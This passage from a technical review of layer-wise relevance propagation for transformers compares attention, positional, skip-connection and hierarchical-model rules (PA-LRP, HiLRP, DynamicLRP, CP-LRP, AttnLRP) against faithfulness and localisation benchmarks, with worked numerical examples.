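$P$ is the set of image tokens, $k$ runs over all tokens, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The first term pushes relevance from the text to the image. The second penalises departures from the model's original probabilities for the next word. After seven optimisation steps, the model produces the word and LIME discards the adjustments. As in ISNet, the optimiser differentiates through the relevance calculation, but LIME never changes the model's weights.

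On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture, LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best competing method reached 87.0%. In longer image descriptions, the share of sentences that mention an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. The descriptions also named fewer of the objects present, 72% instead of 75.2%, while several competing methods raised this share. Two other models named slightly more objects with LIME. The gain on POPE was smaller for the newer Qwen2.5-VL, whose accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.4%.

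Like ISNet's maps, the relevance that LIME optimises can't be evidence that the method works, so Allouche and Keshet ran the same optimisation with different targets.

| Target of the optimisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 83.2% |
| Raise random tokens | 83.4% |
| Raise all image tokens (LIME) | 90.4% |
| Lower all image tokens | 82.7% |
| Raise only the tokens that show the object | 92.1% |
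| Lower only the tokens that show the object | 79.8% |

The result with the random target shows that not every disturbance of the keys and values helps. The last two rows show that the tokens containing the object matter most, as expected if their relevance reflects what the model uses.

These controls cover only questions about objects that are in the picture, so the right answer is always "yes". They show that LIME makes the model overlook fewer objects, but they don't show that it hallucinates less, because a hallucination on this benchmark is a "yes" for an object that isn't there. A general tendency to say "yes" would also raise these accuracies. The improvement on the full benchmark, which includes absent objects, is evidence against such a tendency, but Allouche and Keshet did not report results for the random and reversed targets on it.

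They also reason that relevance must move from text to image because the total is conserved. With AttnLRP, the total is only approximately conserved, because the softmax absorbs an amount that depends on the attention weights, and LIME changes those weights when it adjusts the keys. The controls vary which tokens gain relevance but not the method that computes it, so they don't show whether the softmax rule is needed or whether CP-LRP would steer the model equally well.

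## How are positions, windows and other transformer parts handled?

Rules for attention and normalisation don't cover every part of a transformer. A transformer also encodes the order of its tokens, and each of its blocks adds its output to its input. Many image models also merge tokens or limit attention to small windows. If one of these parts has no suitable rule, relevance can disappear or multiply there, often without making the map look wrong.

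### Positions

Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so transformers use a *positional encoding*. Some models, including the image classifier DeiT, add a vector for each position to the token's embedding. These vectors are either learned during training or computed from a fixed formula of sines and cosines. LLaMA and many other language models instead use *rotary* encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer.

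Earlier LRP methods give relevance only to the words or patches. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that this loses the relevance of the positions. Their method, positional-aware LRP (PA-LRP), redefines the input. Token $i$ becomes a pair

$$\big(E_i,\ (P_{i,1}, \dots, P_{i,K})\big)$$

where $E_i$ is the embedding of the word or patch and $P_{i,k}$ is its positional encoding in layer $k$. Each encoding collects its own relevance. If the model adds positions only at the input, one encoding per token is enough.

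For an encoding that the model adds to the embedding, PA-LRP uses LRP-ε:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(z_i), \qquad z_i = P_i + E_i$$

If the patch contributes 3 and the position 1 to an entry with relevance 2, the patch receives 1.5 and the position 0.5. A learned position vector is the same for every image, so without this rule it acts like a bias and its share of the relevance is missing from the map. In the Tiny, Small and Base versions of DeiT, that share was 17%, 22% and 9% of the total.

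Rotary encoding multiplies the query and key at position $i$ by a rotation matrix $M_i$, whose angles grow in proportion to $i$. The attention score then depends only on the distance between two tokens:

$$(M_i q_i)^{\top}(M_j k_j) = q_i^{\top} M_{j-i}\, k_j$$

For example, suppose the rotation is 60° per position and the query and key are both (1, 0). Their score is 1 at the same position, 0.5 one position apart and −0.5 two apart. PA-LRP treats the rotation as a second factor in a product and applies AttnLRP's equal split, so the rotation matrix receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key:

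$$R(M_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(M_i q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(M_i k_i)$$

A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its embedding and the positive relevance of its positions in all layers. This step discards negative relevance, so the scores no longer add up to the logit, even though the rules were introduced partly to ensure this conservation.

The argument is stronger for encodings added at the input than for rotary ones. At a given position, the rotation is a fixed linear map, and Nishankar and colleagues treat it as one in HiLRP. All the relevance then continues to the query and key, so none is missing. The equal split also doesn't depend on how much the position matters. At position zero, the matrix rotates by 0° but still receives half the relevance. PA-LRP's "positional relevance" in LLaMA therefore largely measures how much relevance passes through a token's queries and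 keys.

Bakish and colleagues also construct a small model to show that the older rules are unfaithful. It uses ALiBi, which encodes position by adding a term to each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The query, key and value weights are all zero, and every value is a constant $b$. The second token's output is then $b$ times its distance from the first token, which is 1, and standard LRP gives both tokens zero relevance. But zero is the right score for the words, since changing them would not change the output. The model also has no softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights would add up to one, and the output would be $b$ regardless of the tokens' positions.

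PA-LRP's rule for ALiBi splits the distance $i - j$ into the positions $i$ and $j$. When token 101 attends to token 100, the distance is 1, and each position receives about a hundred times the relevance assigned to the distance. None of the reported experiments uses a model with ALiBi.

### What the positional rules add in practice

The experiments on language models use film reviews, multiple-choice questions and Wikipedia text. Each cell in the next table gives the area under the activation curve (higher is better), then the error in the model's output (lower is better), both from a test that restores the tokens in order of relevance. "Positions only" ranks the tokens by positional relevance alone.

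| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | 0.779 / 7.63 | 0.771 / 6.79 | 0.796 / 6.52 |
| TinyLLaMA, film reviews | 0.803 / 8.07 | 0.788 / 3.92 | 0.806 / 4.92 |
| LLaMA 3-8b, multiple choice | 0.365 / 66.4 | 0.374 / 61.0 | 0.377 / 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3-8b, next word | 0.559 / 41.7 | 0.557 / 40.5 | 0.562 / 40.5 |

PA-LRP improves on AttnLRP in every row, though mostly by a small amount. The largest gain is in TinyLLaMA's error, which falls by 39%. The 51% that Bakish and colleagues report is for the positions-only version. In a second test, which removes tokens instead of restoring them, TinyLLaMA's error was slightly higher with PA-LRP than with AttnLRP (4.08 versus 4.03).

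It is unclear how much of PA-LRP's gain comes from its treatment of positions. Without the step that collects positive relevance separately in each layer and sums it over layers, its activation score for LLaMA 2 falls from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The published tables do not include AttnLRP with a similar step, so the improvement may come more from this step than from the new rules.

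On DeiT, PA-LRP did better than AttnLRP when the test removed the least relevant pixels first. The area under the accuracy curve rose from 52.2 to 55.0 for the Base model and from 43.8 to 50.1 for Tiny. When the test removed the most relevant pixels first, AttnLRP was ahead in three of six comparisons. PA-LRP's maps matched object outlines slightly better, raising pixel accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Bakish and colleagues note that positional relevance tends to cover the whole object, while AttnLRP highlights a few patches, such as a bird's beak.

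All these tests hide parts of the input or compare the map with an outline. A direct test of positional relevance would be to move individual words or patches without changing them, then check whether moving the tokens with the highest positional scores changes the output most.

### Skip connections

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward through a transformer or a ResNet, and it has to split relevance between each block and the skip connection that carries the input past that block.

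Suppose the skip connection contributes 3 and the block contributes −1, and their sum, 2, has a relevance of 2. The table shows three ways to divide this relevance between the skip connection and the block.

| Method | Skip connection | Block |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the signed contributions | 3 | −1 |
| Equally | 1 | 1 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first row is LRP-0 applied to a sum. Implementations based on Gradient×Input, including HiLRP's, produce this result automatically because an addition passes the same gradient to both branches. It also matches leave-one-out at this sum, since removing the block's contribution would raise the total from 2 to 3. Chefer and colleagues found that this rule gives very large scores to large contributions that nearly cancel.

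Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compared the other two methods. With $h_s$ for the output of the skip connection and $h_m$ for that of the block, their preferred rule is

$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\, R, \qquad R_m = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\, R$$

It applies to each entry separately and conserves relevance exactly. Like Chefer and colleagues' rescaling, it keeps the scores small but makes a block that lowers the output appear to support that output.

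Some skip connections in ResNet-50 pass the input on unchanged, while others apply a linear map to adjust its size. Otsuki and colleagues also tested whether the first kind should receive relevance. The score below, measured on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, is the area under the curve when pixels are inserted in order of relevance minus the area when they are deleted.

| Split | No relevance for unchanged skips | Relevance for all skips |
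|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| By absolute size | 0.510 | 0.545 |

The best version clearly beats Grad-CAM, which scored 0.371, but most of that lead may not come from the split. Otsuki and colleagues also round the finished map to eight levels, because the unrounded relevance concentrated too heavily in irrelevant areas. One version scored 0.510 with rounding and 0.376 without it. Rounding can create ties between pixels but never reverses their order, so the gain must come from how the test orders tied pixels, which is unrelated to what the network used.

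The comparison also omits the signed split, and it uses the z⁺ rule, whose maps hardly depend on the class, in all other layers. It supports giving relevance to every skip connection in this setting. Otsuki and colleagues left transformers to future work.

Other methods adapt the split to their own rules. Nyiri and Gibaru found visible artefacts when they added the relevance of the two paths without first bringing it to the same scale. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) estimates the relative effect of the attention path and sends the remaining relevance through the skip connection, so a block that barely changes its input contributes little to the map.

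### Windows and merged tokens

A standard vision transformer keeps the same grid of tokens throughout, and every token can attend to every other. Hierarchical transformers reduce the grid as they go, much as convolutional networks do. The best known, Swin, also restricts attention to small windows, which it shifts between layers so that information can cross their borders. Other models shorten the list of keys and values, or use *linear attention*, which replaces the softmax with a calculation that takes less compute.

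*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) applied LRP to a Swin-type network that models the atmosphere. It used the identity rule for LayerNorm and split relevance equally at skip connections. Swin shifts its windows by rolling the grid so that tokens leaving one edge re-enter at the other. The software has to roll the relevance back by the same amount to keep the map aligned with the geographical grid.

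HiLRP, from Nishankar and colleagues, replaces such model-by-model solutions with rules for four types of operation.

| Operation | Examples | Treatment of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value projections, pooling, merging tokens | LRP-γ |
| Product of two inputs | Attention weights times values | One factor counts as constant, the other receives everything |
| Normalisation or gating | LayerNorm, softmax, the denominator in linear attention | The denominator or gate counts as constant |
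| Reindexing | Cutting windows, shifting them, separating attention heads | Relevance moves back with its number |

If every operation conserves relevance, any network that combines these operations in any order does too. A new architecture then needs no new rules, because each of its parts can be assigned to one of the four types.

Merging tokens looks like a special operation, but it consists of two of these types. Swin takes the embeddings of four neighbouring tokens, joins them into one long list and multiplies the list by a weight matrix. Joining is reindexing, and the multiplication is an ordinary linear map:

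$$y = W\,[a_1;\, a_2;\, a_3;\, a_4] + b$$

For example, suppose the four tokens have one value each, 3, 1, 2 and 0, with weights 1, −1, 0.5 and 1 and no bias. Their contributions are 3, −1, 1 and 0, so the merged token's value is 3. If its relevance is also 3, LRP-γ with HiLRP's setting of γ = 0.25 gives the four tokens relevances of about 2.81, −0.75, 0.94 and 0. Each share then returns to its token's original place in the grid.

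HiLRP uses CP-LRP in attention, so queries and keys receive no relevance. In the paper's ablation, CP-LRP kept 82% of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 29%. On ViT-B, however, the softmax rule gave better localisation.

### How a broken map can look right

Nishankar and colleagues also extended AttnLRP to hierarchical models by using its rules where they fit and ordinary gradients elsewhere. On four of five models, the relevance summed to zero. This happens because some layers without a rule, such as those that merge tokens, contain normalisation. As shown earlier, the Gradient×Input scores below such a layer sum to zero regardless of what the layer receives from above.

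This mistake is easy to make in software. In a widely used library of image models, some normalisation layers bypass a change made to the standard layer, so they keep their ordinary gradients and no error message appears. HiLRP's code therefore stops if any normalisation layer runs unmodified.

On Swin, the relevance instead summed to about three times the logit. The paper does not identify the cause, but ordinary gradients can produce such an excess when two computed quantities are multiplied.

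The faulty maps still looked convincing. Scores that add up to zero can have a clear maximum, as with the 0.51, −0.61 and 0.10 that LayerNorm produced earlier. The *pointing game* counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object, so it checks only this maximum. The first four columns of figures below give the pointing-game score on 100 images. The last two give the sum of relevance at the pixels divided by the logit, which would be 1 under exact conservation.

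| Model | Grad-CAM | LIME | AttnLRP | HiLRP | Sum, AttnLRP | Sum, HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 | – | – |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | – | – |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
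| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

(LIME here is the older explanation method, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered images.)

AttnLRP scored 0.93 for localisation on EfficientViT-B2 even though its relevance summed to zero, and it beat HiLRP on Swin even though its relevance was three times too large. Checking localisation alone would not have revealed either problem.

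HiLRP avoids both extremes, but on EfficientViT-B1 its pixel scores still miss 87% of the logit. Nishankar and colleagues say conservation is exact at the token level and attribute the loss to LRP-γ in the first layers, which turn pixels into tokens. That explanation is incomplete, because the LRP-γ formula conserves relevance for any γ if a layer has no bias. HiLRP's sums are more useful than sums of zero, but a pixel's score can't be read as its share of the full logit.

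### What the benchmark shows

The full comparison covers HiLRP and 14 other methods on ten architectures, two of them convolutional. The most striking result is on EfficientViT-B2, where HiLRP scored 0.97 and Grad-CAM scored 0.55, below the 0.61 that randomly placed points would have scored. Grad-CAM needs a late layer that still works as a spatial map of the image, and this model has none.

The paper's abstract attributes the 0.55 to "competing methods", but several other methods scored far higher on this model. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.92. Across the eight transformers in the table, HiLRP has the highest average, as the paper states, with 0.91 compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP and about 0.86 for Grad-CAM and LIME. However, HiLRP's scores vary more than LIME's, ranging from 0.70 to 0.98, while LIME's range from 0.80 to 0.90. With 100 images,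 differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

Nishankar and colleagues found a bigger problem with these scores. A fixed blob in the middle of the frame, which does not depend on the image or the model, can score nearly perfectly in the pointing game because the objects in their photographs are large and mostly central. On two other localisation measures, average precision and overlap with the object, the blob beat every explanation method. A high pointing score on such images is therefore weak evidence even of localisation.

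Nishankar and colleagues also tested *Faithfulness Correlation*, a common score computed by hiding random groups of pixels and checking whether groups with more relevance cause larger drops in the output. Across 118 combinations of model and method, the average scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, while the typical spread between images was 0.23. They conclude that the score can't be told apart from noise, because hiding part of an image barely changes these models' output.

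The statistical claim goes slightly too far because it judges averages over 100 images by the spread between single images. The standard error of such an average would be about 0.02, so some of the averages may differ from zero. They are still so small that ranking methods by them makes little sense.

As an alternative, Nishankar and colleagues estimated Shapley values. They divided each image into segments, added the segments back in 64 random orders, and averaged the change in output that each segment caused. This average accounts for redundancy, which leave-one-out misses. They then computed the rank correlation between these values and each method's relevance on 50 images.

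| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

This is better evidence of faithfulness than the pointing game, because it compares the map with the model's behaviour on altered images. HiLRP and Grad-CAM are too close to separate on Swin and PVT, but the gap on EfficientViT is far larger than the margin of error of about 0.06. AttnLRP is missing from this comparison, so it doesn't show whether repairing conservation made the maps more faithful or only corrected their sum.

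Another test shifts the image by a whole number of windows and checks whether the relevance map shifts with it. On Swin-T, the shifted and original HiLRP maps had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. Swin's internal values change slightly when the image is shifted this way, so a perfect match isn't expected.

HiLRP can also explain outputs other than class scores, such as the similarity CLIP computes between an image and a caption. For a photograph of a koala, the similarity was 0.33 with a matching caption and 0.20 with one about a car. HiLRP traced each similarity back to the pixels, and more of the positive relevance fell on the koala with the matching caption. Nishankar and colleagues present this only as an illustration because CLIP's relevance was spread widely over the image.

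### Models outside the four types

MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolutions and normalises over the entire image. Subtracting the image-wide average makes every location depend on every other, which spreads the relevance out. Nishankar and colleagues tried treating this average as a constant, as they do with the standard deviation in LayerNorm. This worsened localisation without improving conservation, so they left MobileViT-v2 out of their conservation results.

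In the EfficientViT family, the relevance sum depends strongly on γ and becomes far too large as γ approaches zero, so the choice of γ affects whether the scores are valid as well as how the map looks. The rule for deformable attention, in which the network chooses the locations to sample, passed a numerical check but has not been tried on a trained model.

State-space models also need new rules. They replace attention with a running state that each token updates in turn. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, derive rules for VMamba, an image model of this kind. Like DeepLIFT, their method explains the difference between the output for the image and the output for a reference. When both factors of a product $y = ab$ change from their reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$, each receives its own effect and half of the joint effect:

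$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

If an attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and a value from 0 to 4, the rule assigns 0.5 to the weight and 2.5 to the value, the same as the Shapley values in the earlier example. VMamba also multiplies three changing quantities when it adds a token to its state. In that case, the joint effect of each pair of factors is split equally between the two, and the remainder is divided among all three.

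The scores added up almost exactly to the difference in the logit. In perturbation tests, the method beat MambaLRP, an earlier method that holds some of these factors constant, when the tests replaced pixels with the mean colour, but not when they used a blurred image. Kakati and Puhan also changed individual parts of the network and found that the effects did not add up in the way the relevance scores do, so exact conservation accounts for an output without predicting what an intervention will do.

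### Assigning rules automatically

HiLRP still requires someone to decide which type each part of a model belongs to. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works with the *computation graph* instead. Deep learning software records every addition, multiplication and other operation in this graph so that it can calculate gradients. DynamicLRP has relevance rules for 47 operations. It follows the graph backward and applies the matching rule at each step, without changes to the model's code.

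The graph stores only the values needed to compute the gradient. The derivative of $c = a + b$ is 1 for both inputs, so the software doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP uses a placeholder called a *promise* to postpone the division, then continues along the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones.

Suppose $a = 3$ came from doubling a stored value of 1.5. The promise records the doubling, reaches the 1.5 and recalculates the 3. It recovers $b = -1$ in the same way, then divides the relevance between $a$ and $b$ and sends each share down the path it has already explored.

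Skip connections can stall this process. One branch may need a value from an operation further along, while that operation is still waiting for relevance from the first branch. DynamicLRP resolves this by looking ahead for the value without passing on any relevance. Running time still grows in proportion to the size of the graph, as it does for ordinary gradients, and the software can save the paths and reuse them in later explanations of the same model.

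Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models for text, images and sound, including the state-space model Mamba. The rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. Of the 25 exceptions, 24 were one type of splitting operation in Mamba. This figure doesn't measure whether the rules are faithful, and the faithfulness tests covered only four of the models.

Two of these were language models answering SQuAD v2 questions. The most relevant token lay inside the correct answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. It lay inside the model's own answer in 97.5% and 98.6% of cases, respectively. The second comparison is a better test of an explanation, because an explanation should reflect the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. Neither comparison shows that the model relied on the answer's location alone.

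The image tests measured the area between perturbation curves.

| Model and method | Score (higher is better) | Explanations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG-16, Zennit | 1.69 | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16, DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |

Zennit is an established LRP library. The tie on ViT-B/16 is unsurprising, because Lee and Millan Arias set their rules to behave like AttnLRP's recommended version for images, which skips the softmax. It does show that the automatic system can reproduce a hand-built one. On VGG-16, the system beat Zennit only when the least relevant pixels were removed first. Zennit did slightly better when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

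Automating the method still leaves a choice of rules. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance by absolute size, as Otsuki and colleagues do at skip connections. In the example with 3 and −1, the −1 would again receive positive relevance. The result can also depend on how the model is coded. If the graph records a normalisation layer as one operation, the rule for normalisation applies. If the code writes the same calculation as squares, an average and a product, the rules for those operations apply instead and may produce a different map.

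## Which attention rules are more faithful, and how far can the tests be trusted?

A relevance map can depend on how the network is coded. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* criticizes AttnLRP for this problem, which arises even with a product of three numbers. The same paper found that CP-LRP, which holds attention fixed, agrees better with leave-one-out, although AttnLRP did best in earlier perturbation tests. Later comparisons haven't settled which rule is more faithful, because the best rule varies with the model and the test.

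### The order of multiplication

AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Suppose a network multiplies three input-dependent numbers $q$, $k$ and $v$, each equal to 2, so that the output and its relevance are both 8. If the network computes $qk$ first, $qk$ and $v$ receive 4 each, and the 4 for $qk$ then splits into 2 for $q$ and 2 for $k$. If it computes $kv$ first, $q$ receives 4, and $k$ and $v$ receive 2 each.

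| Calculation | $q$ | $k$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, $(qk)v$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| AttnLRP, $q(kv)$ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Both versions compute the same function and have the same gradients. *Implementation invariance* requires that two such networks receive the same explanation, and AttnLRP's rule for products violates it. Leave-one-out satisfies it because it uses only the network's outputs.

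LRP had this weakness before AttnLRP. Earlier researchers found that rearranging ReLUs could change an LRP map without changing the function, and so could batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations in convolutional networks. The usual remedy for batch normalisation is to merge it with the neighbouring layer before computing the map. Treating $qkv$ as one operation and giving each factor a third of the relevance, whatever the order, would work similarly here. The rule that Kakati and Puhan use for triple products in VMamba follows this principle. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* suggests merging whole attention blocks but doesn't work out a rule.

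A standard transformer doesn't allow this regrouping, because the softmax comes between the query–key product and the values. Some linear attention models have no softmax, so they allow both orders. The leave-one-out study used two small networks of this kind with identical weights, which recognised handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. It compared maps by Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

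AttnLRP's maps for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but their correlations with leave-one-out were only 0.07 and −0.07, so the order of multiplication was not the main problem. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks, as its definition guarantees, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so an implementation-invariant method can still describe the model badly.

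The experiment did not include CP-LRP. In the example above, CP-LRP would give all 8 units to $v$ in either order, but only because someone decided in advance that $v$ is the signal and the other factors are gates.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

The main experiment used versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, that others had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers removed one token at a time by excluding it from attention, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with the relevance scores. They also ran perturbation tests. In the table, "gap" is the area between the two perturbation curves, and higher is better. SST contains single sentences, while IMDB contains whole reviews.

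| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP's strong result comes from one measure on one dataset. On SST, its correlation with leave-one-out is more than double AttnLRP's, but AttnLRP does slightly better on the perturbation test. On IMDB, the correlations are practically equal and CP-LRP does better on the perturbation test.

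To find the layers responsible, the researchers replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in selected layers. On SST, changing only the last two layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.26. Changing the last four raised it to 0.47, and the last six to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from changing all twelve. Among single layers, changing layer 10 raised it the most, to 0.32. Changing the first five together raised it only to 0.26. The paper concludes that AttnLRP's softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers and that AttnLRP's rules may even help in the early ones.

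The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. The highest correlation, 0.30, came from using CP-LRP in the first seven to nine layers and AttnLRP in the rest. Switching only layer 11 lowered the correlation to 0.21, and switching only layer 12 lowered it to 0.23. The middle layers benefit from switching on both datasets, but the last ones do not.

The layer experiments also suggest how much the perturbation scores fluctuate. On SST, using CP-LRP in layers 2 to 12 gave a gap of 0.98, and adding layer 1 lowered it to 0.79. Since one early layer can change the score by 0.19, AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP is weak evidence that AttnLRP is more faithful.

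### Is the softmax rule to blame?

The paper gives two reasons why relevance might go wrong in the softmax. One is that a softmax still outputs equal attention weights when all its scores are near zero, so LRP would spread relevance over inputs that had no effect. This reason doesn't fit AttnLRP's rule, which gives no relevance to a score of zero.

The other reason, that a first-order expansion misjudges large scores, is more convincing. Suppose both attention scores in the earlier two-token example are 10. The attention weights are then 0.5 each, and with values of 4 and −2 the output is 1. AttnLRP assigns the scores relevances of 7.5 and −7.5. Setting the first score to zero would lower the output by 3, and setting the second to zero would raise it by 3. The relevances therefore have the right signs but are two and a half times as large as the effects.

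The softmax's contribution to the difference on SST is still unclear, because moving from AttnLRP to CP-LRP also doubles the share of relevance that the values receive. This strengthens the path through attention relative to the skip connection. Giving the values half and discarding the other half would separate the two effects, but the experiments did not test this.

### What leave-one-out misses

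Leave-one-out is a questionable reference for a method meant to account for the whole output. In the product $qkv$, it gives every factor the full 8, so it counts the interaction three times. It gives redundant inputs no credit at all. The verdict usually appears many times in a long review, so removing a single word hardly changes the logit.

This may explain the most surprising figure in the table, leave-one-out's gap of 3.14 on IMDB, which is less than half that of either LRP method. Part of the difference arises because the perturbation test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out scores described single tokens. But adding up the effects of removing single tokens evidently predicts the effect of removing them together poorly, so a higher correlation with leave-one-out is not always an improvement.

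CP-LRP also leaves out part of the computation, and leave-one-out can detect this. Return to the original two-token head, with attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and let a third token supply the query. Setting each token's whole embedding to zero in turn gives the first row below. (This assumes that the layers producing queries, keys and values have no biases.)

| Method | Token with value 4 | Token with value −2 | Token with the query |
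|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.81 | −0.25 | 0.31 |

AttnLRP correlates slightly better with leave-one-out here (0.97 versus 0.92) because it gives the third token some relevance, though still much too little. In this small case, omitting the query causes a larger error than the softmax rule does, but the results on SST suggest the reverse for BERT. Both errors vary in size, so the better rule can differ between networks.

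### Models of cells

A comparison on single-cell models supports this. These models treat a cell somewhat like a sentence, with genes as the words. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) tested both attention rules on three of them. Two are language models that other researchers had adapted to read lists of gene names sorted by gene activity. The third, scGPT, takes gene names together with their activity levels.

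The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's final representation to recognise blood cell types and explained the logit of the predicted type. They then altered genes in order of relevance and measured the gap between the two perturbation curves.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP's attention rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP's attention rule | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
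| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient×Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on two models, by 7% and 4%, and CP-LRP does better on the third, by 15%. Both do much better than the gradient methods, although integrated gradients comes close on Pythia. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the scores to choose a rule for each model rather than to name one rule as better overall.

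For Gemma2, they chose a mixture that holds attention fixed, as CP-LRP does, but splits relevance equally in the gated layers, as AttnLRP does. This is sensible because about half of AttnLRP's original lead on LLaMa 2 came from gated layers rather than attention.

The choice of attention rule hardly mattered in a further experiment, where the researchers joined scGPT to a second network, STATE, to predict how a cell responds when one of its genes is altered. Replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in STATE left the ranking of genes almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two versions of the analysis. However, this changed the rule only in STATE's two transformer layers, while scGPT's twelve kept AttnLRP's rule.

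### Images: localisation against pixel flipping

On ViT-B/16, the best method depends on the metric. *Playing the Network Backward* introduces a game-based method that holds attention fixed. Its temperature setting controls how strongly the game's players favour the most important paths through the network. At a temperature of 1, the game reproduces the αβ rule. A lower temperature concentrates relevance on fewer patches.

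The next table gives results for 565 photographs. *Localisation* is the share of relevance inside the object's outline, and *pixel flipping* removes the first 20% of pixels in order of relevance. *Sensitivity* is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
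| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| αβ rule with fixed attention | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| New method, tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The new method places more relevance on the object than any competitor but is among the weaker ones in pixel flipping. Tuning it for pixel flipping instead improved that score to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. The method kept its localisation advantage on a second set of photographs, Pascal VOC, without new tuning, but the standard LRP rules were again ahead on faithfulness.

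These results don't show that fixed attention improves localisation. With attention fixed and the temperature at its default, the method scored only 0.509. The improvement came with the tuned settings, which include a lower temperature and an adjustment that gives less weight to uncertain attention scores. According to the paper, sharper maps can also leave out evidence outside the object that the network used.

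The sensitivity column is no better a guide. The αβ rule with fixed attention has by far the most stable maps in the table. But after the researchers randomized all the network's weights, the rule's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. The maps may be stable partly because they depend relatively little on what the network has learned.

*Playing the Network Backward* proposes comparing the backward calculations themselves. In the game, each explanation defines a probability for every path $\zeta$ through the network, and the Hellinger distance measures how far two such distributions, $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$, differ:

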